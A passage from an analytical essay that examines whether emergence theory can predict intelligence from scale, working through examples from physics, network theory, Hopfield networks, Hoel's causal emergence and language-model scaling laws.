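Bose's counting rule and the fact that atoms do not disappear as a gas cools made it possible to predict the condensation. Bose did not predict it himself because he was studying light, whose particles can vanish when the energy falls. The general idea that wholes have properties their parts lack would not have distinguished light from rubidium. McKenzie adds that theorists had an advantage in this case because they could start with particles that do not interact. All the successful predictions on his list came from simplified models rather than the full equations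 for a particular material.

Turing's *The Chemical Basis of Morphogenesis* (1952) predicted that chemicals could form a stable pattern by themselves. This is surprising because diffusion, the spreading of a chemical from where there is more to where there is less, normally smooths patterns out. In a simple version, let *u* and *v* be the amounts by which two chemicals differ from an even mixture:

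∂*u*/∂*t* = *u* − 2*v* + ∇²*u*

∂*v*/∂*t* = 2*u* − 3*v* + *d*∇²*v*

The chemical *u* promotes both, and *v* suppresses both. The terms with ∇² describe diffusion, and *d* is how many times faster *v* diffuses than *u*. In a well-stirred tank diffusion makes no difference, and any departure from the even mixture dies away. In an unstirred layer, a small excess of *u* produces more of itself and also more *v*. If *v* spreads fast enough, it suppresses *u* in the surroundings while the original spot survives. A ripple of wavelength *L* grows if

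1 + (3 − *d*)*q* + *dq*² < 0, where *q* = (2π/*L*)².

No wavelength satisfies this unless *d* is greater than 9. Just above that value, the ripples that grow have a wavelength of about 11 units. The equations therefore give both the condition for a pattern and the spacing of its spots or stripes.

In 1952, Turing proposed an explanation for the stripes and spots on animals, which had long been familiar, and biologists then had to test it species by species. He also predicted standing chemical patterns that had not yet been seen. A group in Bordeaux that included Patrick De Kepper produced one in a gel in 1990.

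### A threshold worked in full

Network theory includes an emergent property whose threshold can be derived in a few lines. In a network of *n* points where each pair is linked with the same small probability *p*, a point has on average *c* = *p*(*n* − 1) links. When *c* is small, the network consists of many small clusters, but when *c* is large enough, a single "giant component" connects a substantial fraction of the points. Ray Solomonoff and Anatol Rapoport derived the size of this component in 1951, and Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi proved the main results in 1960.

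Let *S* be the fraction of points in the giant component. A point is outside it only if none of the other *n* − 1 points gives it a way in. Any particular point does so with probability *pS*, since it has to be both linked to the first point and in the giant component itself. The probability of being outside is therefore

1 − *S* = (1 − *pS*)ⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − *cS*/(*n* − 1))ⁿ⁻¹.

As *n* grows, the right-hand side approaches e^(−*cS*), so

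*S* = 1 − e^(−*cS*).

This equation always has the solution *S* = 0. For small *S*, the right-hand side is slightly less than *cS*. If *c* is 1 or less, the right-hand side therefore stays below *S*, and there is no other solution. When *c* is greater than 1, a second solution appears, corresponding to the giant component.

| Average number of links, *c* | Share of points in the giant component, *S* |
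|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.18 |
| 1.5 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.94 |

The number of points does not appear in the final equation. A random network of a thousand points with *c* = 1.5 has a component of about 580 points, while one of a million points with *c* = 0.9 has only small clusters. Making the second network larger without adding links per point would never produce a giant component, so size is the wrong condition for predicting this property.

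The result also depends on the links being random. If the points form separate triangles, each point has two links, for which the formula gives 80%, but no cluster has more than three points. The formula predicts the giant component correctly only in networks that fit the model's assumptions, whether they connect people, computers or, in some recent theories of learning, pieces of knowledge.

### The capacity of Hopfield's network

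The title of Hopfield's 1982 paper on his model of memory attributes "emergent collective computational abilities" to neural networks. He could predict that such a network would retrieve memories because he had found a quantity, which he called energy, that never rises when a unit updates. The network therefore has to settle into a stable state, and his rule for the weights makes the stored patterns low points of the energy.

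Because of the same rule, the network can hold only a limited number of patterns. Suppose a network of *N* units has stored *P* random patterns and is now in one of them. The weights from that pattern push each unit towards its correct value with strength *N* − 1. The weights from the other patterns push it at random, with a typical strength of about √(*PN*). In a network of 1,000 units with 50 patterns, the correct push is 999 and the random one is typically about 220, so almost no unit changes to the wrong value. With 140 patterns, the random push is about 370, and roughly four of the thousand units change to the wrong value at the first step.

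Those errors then disturb the other units. Hopfield's simulations showed that recall deteriorated badly at about 0.15 patterns per unit. In 1985 Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky used methods from the physics of disordered magnets to derive a limit of about 0.14 patterns per unit. Errors stay few below that limit, but above it they multiply until the network loses the pattern. A network of 1,000 units can therefore hold about 140 random patterns, and one of 10,000 units about 1,400.

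This predicts how an ability of an artificial neural network grows with its size, as people want to do when they ask how large a network must be to become intelligent. The prediction was possible because the theorists specified the ability, the rule for the weights and the kind of pattern. A different rule gives a different limit. Elizabeth Gardner calculated in 1988 that with the best possible weights such a network could hold up to two random patterns per unit, about fourteen times as many as under the first rule. Nobody could have calculated either limit from the number of units alone, or from the fact that memory is emergent.

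Kulbashian could reply that he meant harder cases, since he describes emergence as concerned with "intractably complex systems". Trained language models are less uniform than a cold gas or a set of random patterns, and forecasts of their abilities rely more on measured trends than on derivations like these. But on that reply, complexity makes the prediction difficult, rather than a difference in kind.

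## Whether a category can have a theory: cause, change and emergence

Kulbashian groups emergence with "cause", "effect" and "change", and concludes that it is not a theory. Saying that a house fire had a cause, or that it changed the house, explains nothing about the fire. But mathematicians and scientists have developed detailed theories of both causes and change. A word can therefore name a category and also be the subject of a theory, which leaves open whether emergence has a theory too.

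### Theories of change and cause

Calculus is the mathematics of change. Suppose a cup of coffee at 80 °C stands in a room at 20 °C and cools to 50 °C in ten minutes. If *D* is the difference between the two temperatures, and the coffee cools at a rate proportional to that difference, then

d*D*/d*t* = −*kD*,

where *k* is a constant that depends on the cup. Calculus shows that *D* then shrinks by the same factor in every ten minutes. It fell from 60 degrees to 30, so it will fall to 15 in the next ten minutes, when the coffee will be at 35 °C. Nobody could work this out from the statement that things change. Nobody could work it out from calculus alone either, because the rule about cooling comes from experiments.

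The formal theory of causal inference is more recent. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems*, summarise the computer scientist Judea Pearl's version, which has three levels. Association is about which things go together, intervention is about what happens if someone changes one of them, and counterfactuals are about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. To answer questions about interventions, researchers draw a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effects.

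For example, suppose half the patients with some disease have a severe form. Doctors give a drug to 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. Among severe cases, 50% recover with the drug and 40% without it. Among mild cases, 90% recover with it and 80% without it. The drug therefore helps both groups, but overall only 58% of the patients who take it recover, compared with 72% of those who don't, because most of the patients who take it have the severe form.

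In the graph, severity has one arrow to the drug and another to recovery. Pearl's theory then gives the recovery rate if doctors treated everyone:

*P*(recovery | do(drug)) = (0.5 × 0.5) + (0.5 × 0.9) = 0.70.

The "do" marks an intervention. If doctors treated nobody, the rate would be 0.60, so the drug raises recovery by ten percentage points. This calculation is correct only if the graph is correct, and the theory doesn't supply the graph. A researcher has to know or assume that nothing else affects both who gets the drug and who recovers.

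Given specific information, both theories yield predictions that the category alone could not. Kulbashian's comparison therefore does not settle whether a theory of emergence could do the same.

### Whether there is one thing to have a theory of

The philosopher John Heil, in *Emergence explains nothing and is bad science* (2025), contrasts emergence with causation. Philosophers disagree about what causation is, but hardly anyone doubts that it occurs, and they can test their accounts on examples that everyone accepts. An account would be bad if it implied that a rock thrown through a window did not cause the window to break. Heil thinks the competing accounts of emergence, however, seem to be about entirely different phenomena.

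Gas pressure supports Heil's point, since it is emergent by Butterfield's definition but, given kinetic theory, not by Hempel and Oppenheim's. No single theory could cover both senses of emergence, but his point does not rule out a theory of one of them. Researchers who try to measure weak emergence do share an example, the way temperature and pressure arise from the motion of molecules. A successful theory of weak emergence would have no bearing on claims about strong emergence.

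The network scientist Petter Holme, in *A better way of thinking about emergence*, accepts the comparison with causation and would use the two words for complementary kinds of explanation. People use cause and effect to explain one event by another at the same level, and they would use emergence to explain a flock by the behaviour of its birds. Holme invents a typical passage about the wonder of emergence and suggests replacing the word with "causality". The passage then sounds silly, because people are interested in the particular mechanism behind an effect, not in causality itself. He would like them to focus on the particular mechanism when they discuss emergence too.

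### Why unlike materials behave alike

Physicists have a successful theory of why magnets and fluids share an exponent near their critical temperatures. As liquid carbon dioxide and its vapour warm up together in a sealed container, their densities become more alike, and at 31 °C the difference disappears. A magnet similarly loses its magnetisation at a critical temperature, *T*𝒸. Just below that temperature, the difference in density and the magnetisation both follow

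*m* ∝ (*T*𝒸 − *T*)^β.

The exponent β is about 0.33 for carbon dioxide, xenon and magnets whose spins can point only up or down. Physicists call this agreement universality.

Leo Kadanoff and Kenneth Wilson worked out the reason in the 1960s and 1970s. Close to the critical temperature, patches of aligned spins become much larger than the distance between atoms, so the details of any small neighbourhood matter little. Physicists can therefore treat each block of neighbouring spins as a single spin, work out how the blocks affect one another, and repeat the procedure with blocks of blocks. Each round of this procedure, called renormalisation, shrinks most differences between materials, so systems that began with different rules end up with nearly the same one. *A Law of Emergence* (2025) credits the method with explaining universal behaviour by systematically removing microscopic details.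 Yuan and colleagues distinguish it from coarse-graining in general, because renormalisation requires the rule for the blocks to resemble the rule for the parts.

A floor of hexagonal tiles provides a simple example. Each tile is porous with probability *p*, and water can seep from one side of a large floor to the other only if enough porous tiles touch. Group the tiles in threes, and count a group as porous if at least two of its tiles are. The probability that a group is porous is

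*p*′ = *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*).

If *p* is 0.45, this gives 0.43, and repeating the step gives 0.39, then 0.34, and eventually almost zero. Seen from far enough away, the floor is watertight. If *p* is 0.55, the values rise towards 1. Only 0.5 stays the same, so it is the threshold, and this matches the exact threshold for hexagonal tiles.

The same rule shows how fast connected patches of porous tiles grow near the threshold. Each round multiplies a small distance from 0.5 by 1.5, while widths measured in blocks shrink by a factor of √3. The typical width of a patch is therefore proportional to |*p* − 0.5|^(−ν), where

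ν = ln √3 / ln 1.5 ≈ 1.35.

The exact value is 4/3, so the rough grouping rule comes close. For a floor of square tiles, the threshold is about 0.59, but the exponent is still 4/3.

Universality lets physicists predict the exponent for a fluid that nobody has measured, if they know that it is three-dimensional and that its molecules attract each other only at short range. They still have to measure the critical temperature for each substance, or calculate it from the details. It is 31 °C for carbon dioxide and 374 °C for water. Someone who predicts that intelligence will emerge in a large enough network is making a claim about a threshold, and universality can't be used to predict thresholds such as the critical temperature.

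### Shalizi and Moore's measure

Renormalisation works for particular kinds of system, but Shalizi and Moore, in *What Is a Macrostate?*, propose a test of emergence for any system that changes over time. They compare two amounts of information, both measured in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. *C* is the information needed to specify the system's present state, and *E* is the information its past gives about its future. The efficiency of prediction is *E*/*C*, the share of the information about the present that helps predict what comes next. A set of variables emerges from a more detailed set if it is a function of the detailed set and has a higher efficiency.

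They apply this to a cubic centimetre of argon at a fixed temperature and pressure, whose internal energy still fluctuates slightly. Specifying the energy takes 33.3 bits. Over a millisecond, 4.4 bits of new uncertainty arise, which leaves 28.9 useful bits and an efficiency of 0.87. Specifying the state of every molecule takes about 6.6 × 10²⁰ bits, and half of that is useless for prediction after a nanosecond, so the efficiency is 0.5. The energy therefore emerges from the molecules. The comparison favours the molecules, because the energy is predicted a million times further ahead.

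Not every summary passes this test. Some are harder to predict efficiently than the details they summarise. The physicist James Crutchfield calls this "submergence". The result also depends on how often someone takes measurements. If they check the pressure and energy of a litre of gas once a year, one reading doesn't help predict the next.

Shalizi and Moore think such summaries are partly subjective and partly objective. People choose which variables to observe, but whether those variables predict their own future is a fact about the gas. They reject the idea that entropy only measures an observer's ignorance, because an ice cube would then melt when someone became ignorant enough about it. Their test also provides an answer to Kulbashian's claim that emergence entails no quantifiable facts, since anyone who accepts their definition can check the figures for argon.

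### Hoel's effective information

The argon test is about prediction, not causation. Erik Hoel points out in *a primer on causal emergence* that sales of swimwear in June could predict sales of air conditioners in July without causing them. *A Law of Emergence* argues that a large-scale variable is real and useful only if someone can manipulate it with a reliable result, as when a piston changes the pressure of a gas.

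Hoel, a neuroscientist, developed a measure of emergence that uses interventions. In *When the map is better than the territory*, Hoel (2016) imagines setting a system to each of its *n* possible states equally often and recording the state that follows. The effective information is the average number of bits that the chosen state gives about the next one:

*EI* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ Σⱼ *p*ᵢⱼ log₂(*p*ᵢⱼ/*q*ⱼ).

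Here *p*ᵢⱼ is the probability of going from state *i* to state *j*, and *q*ⱼ is the average probability of arriving at *j*. A reliable light switch with two positions carries 1 bit about its bulb, and a reliable dimmer with 256 settings carries 8 bits.

Yuan and colleagues illustrate the theory with a system of four states. From any of the first three, the system moves to one of those three at random. From the fourth, it stays where it is. All four states are equally likely on average, so each *q*ⱼ is 1/4. Each of the first three states contributes log₂((1/3)/(1/4)) = 0.415 bits, and the fourth contributes log₂(1/(1/4)) = 2 bits. The effective information is therefore

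(3 × 0.415 + 2)/4 = 0.81 bits.

If we treat the first three states as one group, the system has two states, and it always stays in the one it started in. The effective information rises to 1 bit. Hoel calls such an increase causal emergence, and compares it to the error-correcting codes used to communicate over a noisy line. The groups are reliable although the individual states are not, because random movement inside a group doesn't change which group the system is in.

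Grouping can raise effective information even without randomness. Hoel also describes a network of six logic gates whose behaviour is completely predictable, but in which many different states lead to the same next state. A suitable grouping raises its effective information from 2.43 bits to 3 bits.

In the first example, the gain increases with the number of random states and approaches a full bit. With seven random states instead of three, the detailed description carries only about 0.54 bits, while the grouped description still carries 1. The system therefore has more causal emergence as it grows, although it never becomes able to do anything new.

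### Whether the gain is real

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)* (2017), attributes the gain to the way Hoel sets up the comparison. Choosing each of the four states equally often means choosing the group of three 75% of the time. Hoel's calculation for the groups instead chooses each group 50% of the time. If the choices match, the two descriptions always carry the same information in this example:

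| How often the experimenter chooses each state | Four states | Two groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 (groups 3/4 and 1/4) | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| 1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/2 (groups 1/2 and 1/2) | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Hoel compares the 0.81 in the first row with the 1 in the second. Aaronson argues more generally that someone who knows the exact state can work out the group, so knowing the exact state must be at least as useful for predicting the future as knowing the group. He accepts that higher-level causes exist, in the ordinary sense that he scratched his nose because it itched, but denies that they are a problem for reductionism.

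Hoel replies in his primer that matching the choices would make ordinary causal claims absurd. To measure how strongly a light switch affects a bulb, an experimenter would have to count the arrangements of atoms that correspond to "up" and "down" and choose each position accordingly. In practice, people try both positions equally often. This is a good reason to use equal choices when studying switches, but it does not show that the grouped description contains information missing from the detailed one. As the second row of the table shows, the detailed description also carries 1 bit if the experimenter makes the same choices. Hoel concedes that nobody has proved that effective information is the only correct measure of causation.

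A later example from Hoel makes the original measure look more arbitrary. Suppose eight states form two groups of four, and the system moves at random within whichever group it is in. This closely resembles the four-state system, but the effective information is 1 bit both before and after grouping, so there is no causal emergence. Because the groups are the same size, choosing all the states equally often also means choosing the groups equally often. Grouping increased the effective information of the four-state system only because one group was larger.

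In *Causal Emergence*, Eberhardt and Lee (2022) criticise Hoel's definition of an intervention on a group, which averages over its members equally. The result is ambiguous if the members have different effects. Total cholesterol, for example, includes two kinds of lipid that may have opposite effects on heart disease, so the effect of raising the total depends on which kind increases. Eberhardt and Lee construct a three-state system in which merging two states raises the effective information, even though one of them moves to the third state 20% of the time and the other only 10%. The increase is tiny, from 0.6787 to 0.6788 bits, but Hoel's rule still selects the grouped description.

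They also found that the best grouping can depend on how often someone observes the system. In another three-state example, merging two states scores highest on the measure if the observer looks at every step, but merging none scores highest if the observer looks at every second step. They note that the measure describes what a system could do if something put it into each group of states equally often. It does not show whether anything in nature does so.

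### The revised theory

Hoel later acknowledged in *Now published* that the mathematics of the original theory had "holes and flaws". *Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel, 2025) starts instead from two features of a strong cause, sufficiency (the effect reliably follows the cause) and necessity (the effect does not occur without it). For the systems discussed here, combining general versions of these features amounts to dividing the information by its largest possible value, which is log₂ *n* bits for *n* states.

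The four-state system then scores 0.81/2, or 0.41, and the grouped system scores 1. The system of eight states in two equal groups now has causal emergence too, because its score rises from 0.33 to 1. Hoel still recommends choosing the states at each level equally often, but the theory no longer depends on doing so. With Aaronson's matched choices, for example, the four-state system's score still rises from 0.41 to 0.81.

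The revised measure answers the objection that causal emergence exists only because of mismatched choices. But with matched choices, both descriptions carry 0.81 bits, and the score doubles because the maximum falls from 2 bits to 1. Much like Shalizi and Moore's measure, it therefore shows that less of the grouped description is wasted, not that it carries more information. Aaronson's point that the exact state is at least as useful for prediction still holds.

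Hoel does not dispute that, but he argues that predicting an effect is different from identifying its cause. The positions of all the particles in a room would let someone predict that a thermostat will read 20 °C. The reading required the room to be at that temperature, but it did not require that exact arrangement of particles, because countless others would have produced it. This is a reasonable account of why people name the temperature as the cause. It also explains why Hoel's gains disappear in a system where each state leads to exactly one next state and no two states lead to the same one. Each exact state is then both sufficient and necessary for the next, so grouping states cannot improve on it.

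### From measuring emergence to forecasting it

Different measures can give different results about what is emergent. Hoel's example shows emergence by both of his measures but not by Shalizi and Moore's test. Their method treats two histories as the same state if they give the same probabilities for the future, so it merges the three random states in the example before calculating the efficiency. The efficiency is then 1 with or without Hoel's grouping.

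*Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* handles such disagreements by defining emergence relative to a property the researcher chooses. A coarser description is emergent if it improves on the detailed one in that property, is more than a change of names, and meets any other conditions the researcher has set. The paper includes two networks of 450 points, each reduced to nine communities. The reduction improves all three measures of how closely connected the points are in one network and worsens all three in the other. The number of points could not have been used to predict this difference, since it was the same in both.

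All these measures require someone to specify the system first. *Engineering Emergence* (Jansma and Hoel, 2025) extends the revised theory to every grouping of a system's states, but limits it to causal models "already known in their entirety". Even eight states can be grouped in 4,140 ways, and the largest systems in the paper had 40 states. A network of 100 units that can each be on or off has about 10³⁰ states. Researchers can use approximations for larger systems. McKenzie describes a study that applied Hoel's original measure to the protein networks of more than 1,800 species and generally found more causal emergence in multicellular organisms than in single-celled ones. That study also used networks that biologists had already mapped.

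Jansma and Hoel can design a system so that causal emergence appears at one chosen level and nowhere else. They arrange some of its states in cycles, and only merging a whole cycle into a single state simplifies the cycle. They can predict where emergence will appear because they choose every transition. The developers of a language model choose its size and training procedure, but they do not know in advance which transitions training will produce. They could therefore measure the model's causal emergence, at least approximately, only after training it.

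Even if someone could forecast a larger network's score, they couldn't tell from it what the network could do, because the measures concern how reliably one state leads to another, regardless of what the states are for. For example, a light switch that always works gets the highest possible score on Hoel's revised measure.

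## The arguments that scale will produce intelligence

No measure of emergence gives a size at which a network becomes intelligent, but people have other reasons for expecting intelligence from larger networks. Some point to the brain, where intelligence arose from a great many neurons. Others note that language models have improved steadily with scale, and expect this to continue until the models are intelligent. Still others argue that predicting text very well requires understanding what it is about, so a network that learns to do this must acquire that understanding.

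Only the argument from brains needs a theory of emergence, because it goes straight from the number of parts to intelligence. The argument from trends relies on measurements, and the argument from prediction relies on a claim about what prediction requires.

### The argument from brains

1. Intelligence emerged from the neurons of the human brain.
2. It emerged because the brain had enough connected neurons.
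3. Engineers can build an artificial network with as many connected units.

*Conclusion:* a large enough artificial network will be intelligent.

The argument depends almost entirely on the premise that the brain had *enough* neurons. That premise is the kind of law that Hempel and Oppenheim required of an explanation, and nobody can derive it from the fact that intelligence is emergent.

In *Intelligence as an Emergent Behavior; or, The Songs of Eden* (1988), the computer designer Daniel Hillis described the appeal of this argument long before anyone could test it. He wrote that it would be "very convenient" if intelligence emerged from randomly connected neurons as snowflakes emerge from water molecules. An engineer could then wire up a big enough network and wait for it to start thinking, without first understanding intelligence. He thought the idea also comforted people who fear a mechanical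 explanation of the mind, since they could accept that the brain obeys physics and still believe that nobody can explain thought. But he found that the concept of emergence gives no guidance on how to build such a system or insight into why it would work.

Hillis did not think engineers need a complete theory, however. One of his examples is a simulated fluid made of identical particles that move at a single speed along the lines of a hexagonal grid and collide like billiard balls. Real molecules behave differently, yet the model produces realistic whirlpools and turbulence. Its programmers did not have to solve the equations of fluid flow or know the forces between molecules, but they did have to know which features of a fluid to keep, such as the conservation of energy. The shape of the grid also matters. In an earlier model with a square grid, the flow depends on the direction of the grid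 lines, and adding more particles does not correct this.

His other example is a program that evolved ways to sort numbers. Each simulated individual carried a sorting program, and those with more accurate and efficient programs were more likely to survive and have offspring. After tens of thousands of generations, a population of hundreds of thousands had evolved very efficient programs. Hillis did not understand in detail how they worked, and he admitted that if the simulation had failed, he would have had little idea how to fix it. But he did know how to score a sorting program. People who train neural networks are in a similar position. The example shows that people can build things they do not fully understand, but it gives no reason to think that size alone is enough to produce intelligence.

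Hillis also estimated how much information an intelligent machine would have to store. Experiments suggest that people can memorise at most about one "chunk" per second, and a chunk contains less than 100 bits. Someone who learned at that rate for 16 hours a day, which is 57,600 seconds, and forgot nothing would by the age of twenty have stored less than

100 × 57,600 × 365 × 20 ≈ 42 billion bits.

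Hillis knew of no evidence that anyone sustains more than a few bits per second, and 2.4 bits per second would give a total of one billion bits. He settled on that total, or 125 megabytes, give or take a factor of 100.

OpenAI's 2019 language model, GPT-2, had 1.5 billion parameters, which take up 24 billion bits at 16 bits each. It wrote fluent paragraphs but was far from humanlike intelligence. This is consistent with Hillis's estimate, which was of what an intelligent machine would need, not the size at which any machine would begin to think. He expected the emergent part of the system to be only a foundation, which people would then have to teach, much as they teach a child.

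### Neuron counts

If the total number of neurons determined intelligence, elephants should be more intelligent than people. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel et al., 2014) reports 257 billion neurons in the brain of an African elephant, three times the human average. However, 97.5% of them are in the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement. The cerebral cortex, which is central to language and planning, has far fewer.

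| | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cerebral cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| African elephant | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |

The human figures are averages from *The uniqueness of the human brain*. According to *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying Cortical Evolution in Mammals*, the elephant's cortex is twice as large as ours but has only a third as many neurons. The elephant therefore ranks first in brain size, cortex size and total neurons, while people rank first only in the number of neurons in the cortex.

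Choosing that number because it gives the expected ranking would be circular, and it may not give that ranking for other animals. One estimate from 2014 gives the long-finned pilot whale about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex. *The uniqueness of the human brain* reports three studies in which the counts for individual human cortices ranged from 7.2 billion to 32 billion, although the methods differed. If human intelligence requires a minimum number of cortical neurons, that minimum is at most 7.2 billion, not far above the elephant's 5.6 billion.

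The cerebellum normally holds about four-fifths of the neurons in a human brain, and it is usual among mammals for it to hold most of them. *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla* found that in five species of hoofed mammals, the cerebellum had 82% of the brain's neurons but only 11% of its mass. Hillis had suggested studying patients with brain damage to find out which parts of the brain are needed for thought. In 2014 doctors in China described a 24-year-old woman who had grown up without a cerebellum. She had learned to walk and talk late and was unsteady on her feet, but she could hold a conversation and had a daughter.

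This shows that the location and connections of neurons matter as well as their number. It does not show that size is irrelevant, and a very small brain probably could not support human intelligence. It is also unclear which number an artificial network would have to match. The brain has 86 billion neurons. Hillis cites an estimate of about 10¹⁵ connections between them, and he estimates that the brain stores 10⁹ bits. The largest of these numbers is a million times the smallest.

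### The Human Brain Project

Kulbashian's main example of the argument from brains is the Human Brain Project, which the European Union launched in 2013. Its early plans included simulating the whole human brain on a supercomputer. Its founder, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, had said in 2009 that a detailed artificial brain was possible within ten years. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising the project's narrow approach and its management. The project was then reorganised to focus on tools for other researchers.

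The project ended in 2023 after spending about €600 million. It produced a detailed atlas of the brain, a shared computing platform called EBRAINS, two computers with brain-like designs, and models of individual patients' brains to help surgeons treat epilepsy. It did not produce a simulation of a whole human brain. In 2015 Markram's separate Blue Brain Project simulated about 31,000 neurons from a rat's cortex, and a human brain has more than two million times as many.

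The outcome is not evidence against the premise that enough neurons produce intelligence, because nobody built a network of the required size. Markram also wanted to reproduce the types of neuron and their connections in detail, rather than simply connect a large number of units. The task was so hard because of this detail. A researcher who knew which details intelligence depends on could have left out the rest, as the physicists did with their simulated fluid.

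### A universal principle of emergence

The philosopher Vladimír Havlík believes that neural networks follow universal principles of emergence. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (Havlík, 2025) groups them with systems in physics, chemistry and biology in which many similar parts interact in a nonlinear way. Without nonlinearity, extra layers in a network would add nothing. If one layer doubled every number and the next tripled it, a single layer that multiplied by six could replace them. With a nonlinear rule between them, the layers can compute things together that no single layer could.

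The argument from brains needs a theory on which size is enough, and Havlík does not offer one. He calls scale essential but says that abilities also depend on the network's design, its data, its training and the way people prompt it. He points out that phase transitions in physics depend on quantities such as temperature, and that the large number of particles is only a precondition. He leaves open what further abilities networks might acquire.

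He also argues that nobody can deduce a network's abilities from its individual neurons, so the only way to discover those abilities is to train the network. If so, nobody can use the principle to forecast intelligence in a network before training it. To show how sensitive networks are, he cites an experiment in which changing a single starting weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ affected the trained network as much as replacing all the starting weights with new random ones. Such sensitivity makes predicting individual parameters hopeless, but it does not rule out predicting the loss.

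### The argument from trends

1. The loss of language models has fallen along a power law as computation has grown.
2. It will continue to do so.
3. As the loss falls, models gain new abilities, which will eventually amount to intelligence.

*Conclusion:* enough computation will produce an intelligent model.

The premises about the loss make up the loss version of the scaling hypothesis. The premise about abilities is the ability version plus the claim that the new abilities will include intelligence.

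The best-known early measurements come from OpenAI. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and found that, when they divided the computation well between network size and training time, the loss followed

*L* = (*C*₀/*C*)^0.05,

where *C* is the computation and *C*₀ is a constant. Ten times the computation multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, so the loss falls by about 11%. The table gives the loss in their formula, with computation in petaflop-days (one is about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations). The last column converts the loss into the typical probability that the model gives to the correct token, e^(−*L*).

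| Computation (petaflop-days) | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.66 | 7% |
| 10 | 2.37 | 9% |
| 100 | 2.11 | 12% |
| 1,000 | 1.88 | 15% |

The loss falls steadily along this curve, but halving it takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much computation. The curve is also very regular. Starting from different random numbers changed the loss by only about 0.02, and changing the ratio of a network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 had little effect.

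A pure power law cannot continue forever, because it would eventually bring the loss close to zero. Nobody can be certain how a stranger will finish the sentence "My favourite colour is", so some loss must remain. Kaplan and colleagues accepted that the curve would have to flatten, although they saw no sign of it. Later formulas therefore include a floor. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the usual form, which is

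*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β,

where *E* is the floor, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. The term with *N* is the error from having too small a network, and the term with *D* is the error from having too little text. Researchers at DeepMind published values for the constants in 2022. With 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, these give

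*L* = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94.

Ten times the parameters and ten times the text take a hundred times the computation and lower the loss to 1.81, a reduction of about 6%. The formula without a floor gives 21%. If only the network grows, the error from limited text remains and the loss can never fall below 1.85, so "a large enough network" is the wrong condition even for reaching a given loss.

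### Scaling laws in 2026

Kaplan and colleagues originally recommended using most of any increase in computation to train a larger network, so that ten times the computation would mean about 5.4 times the parameters and 1.9 times the text. DeepMind later found that parameters and text should grow in roughly equal proportion, about 3.2 times each for the same increase, according to the survey *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026). Many existing models had been too large for the amount of text their developers trained them on.

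The regularity has held up. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that ordinary next-token models still follow approximate power laws over the budgets it tested. But the loss also depends on the training method. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) introduces a method that improves computational efficiency by up to 40%. In tests on networks with 45 million to 2.6 billion parameters, the benefit did not shrink in the larger networks.

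A forecast made before training is a stronger test of a scaling law than a good fit to existing models. *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026) reports one for networks whose units send brief pulses, as nerve cells do. Its formula, fitted at four smaller computing budgets, predicted a loss of 2.74 for a run with ten times the computation of the largest. The measured loss was 2.76, though the run was small by commercial standards.

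*From Approximation to Emergence* still warns against treating a scaling law as a universal theorem, because the slope differs between settings. The supply of text is another limit. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that the standard formula comes from a time when fresh text was easy to get. The formula does not distinguish between new text and text the model has already seen, so it cannot predict what happens when developers run short and repeat their data.

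Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and prominent early supporter of scaling, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Ilya Sutskever* (2025) that 2020 to 2025 had been an "age of scaling" and that the data would run out. He doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. By then, companies were also using a lot of computation for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Patel remarked that he knew of no similarly clean law for this kind of training. Models improved greatly over the following year, but developers changed their methods as well as the scale, so the improvement alone does not show how much scale contributed.

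Even a perfect forecast of the loss would not reveal which abilities a model will have. Suppose that one token in a million is the last digit of a sum. A model that guesses this digit at random has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3, on that token, while a model that can add has a loss of almost zero. Learning to add therefore lowers the average loss by about 0.0000023, which is thousands of times smaller than the variation between training runs and too small to see in the loss curve.

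### The argument from prediction

1. Training makes a network better at predicting text.
2. To predict text well enough, a network has to represent what produced it, including the world it describes and the thoughts of its writers.
3. A network that represents these things well enough is intelligent.

*Conclusion:* enough training on prediction will produce an intelligent network.

Unlike the argument from trends, this argument includes a reason why a lower loss should bring new abilities. Sutskever gave a well-known version of it to Patel in March 2023: "Predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality". He argued that people's writing results from their thoughts, feelings and ideas, so a network could deduce these from the text. He thought it might even surpass the people it learned from by working out what someone with more insight than any real person would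 say.

Addition is a simple case. A network that has seen only some of the possible three-digit sums in its training text cannot answer all the others from memory, so if it reliably gets new sums right, it must be doing something equivalent to addition. The premise about representation is convincing here because the rule for the answers is exact and there are too many cases to memorise.

Most text is not like that. To predict an astrology column, a network needs to represent what astrologers believe, which includes very little truth about how planets affect people's lives. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, made a broader objection in *Richard Sutton* (2025). When Patel suggested that imitating so much text would require a model of the world, Sutton answered that language models mimic people who have such a model, which is different from having one. In his view, they learn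 what a person would say rather than what will happen.

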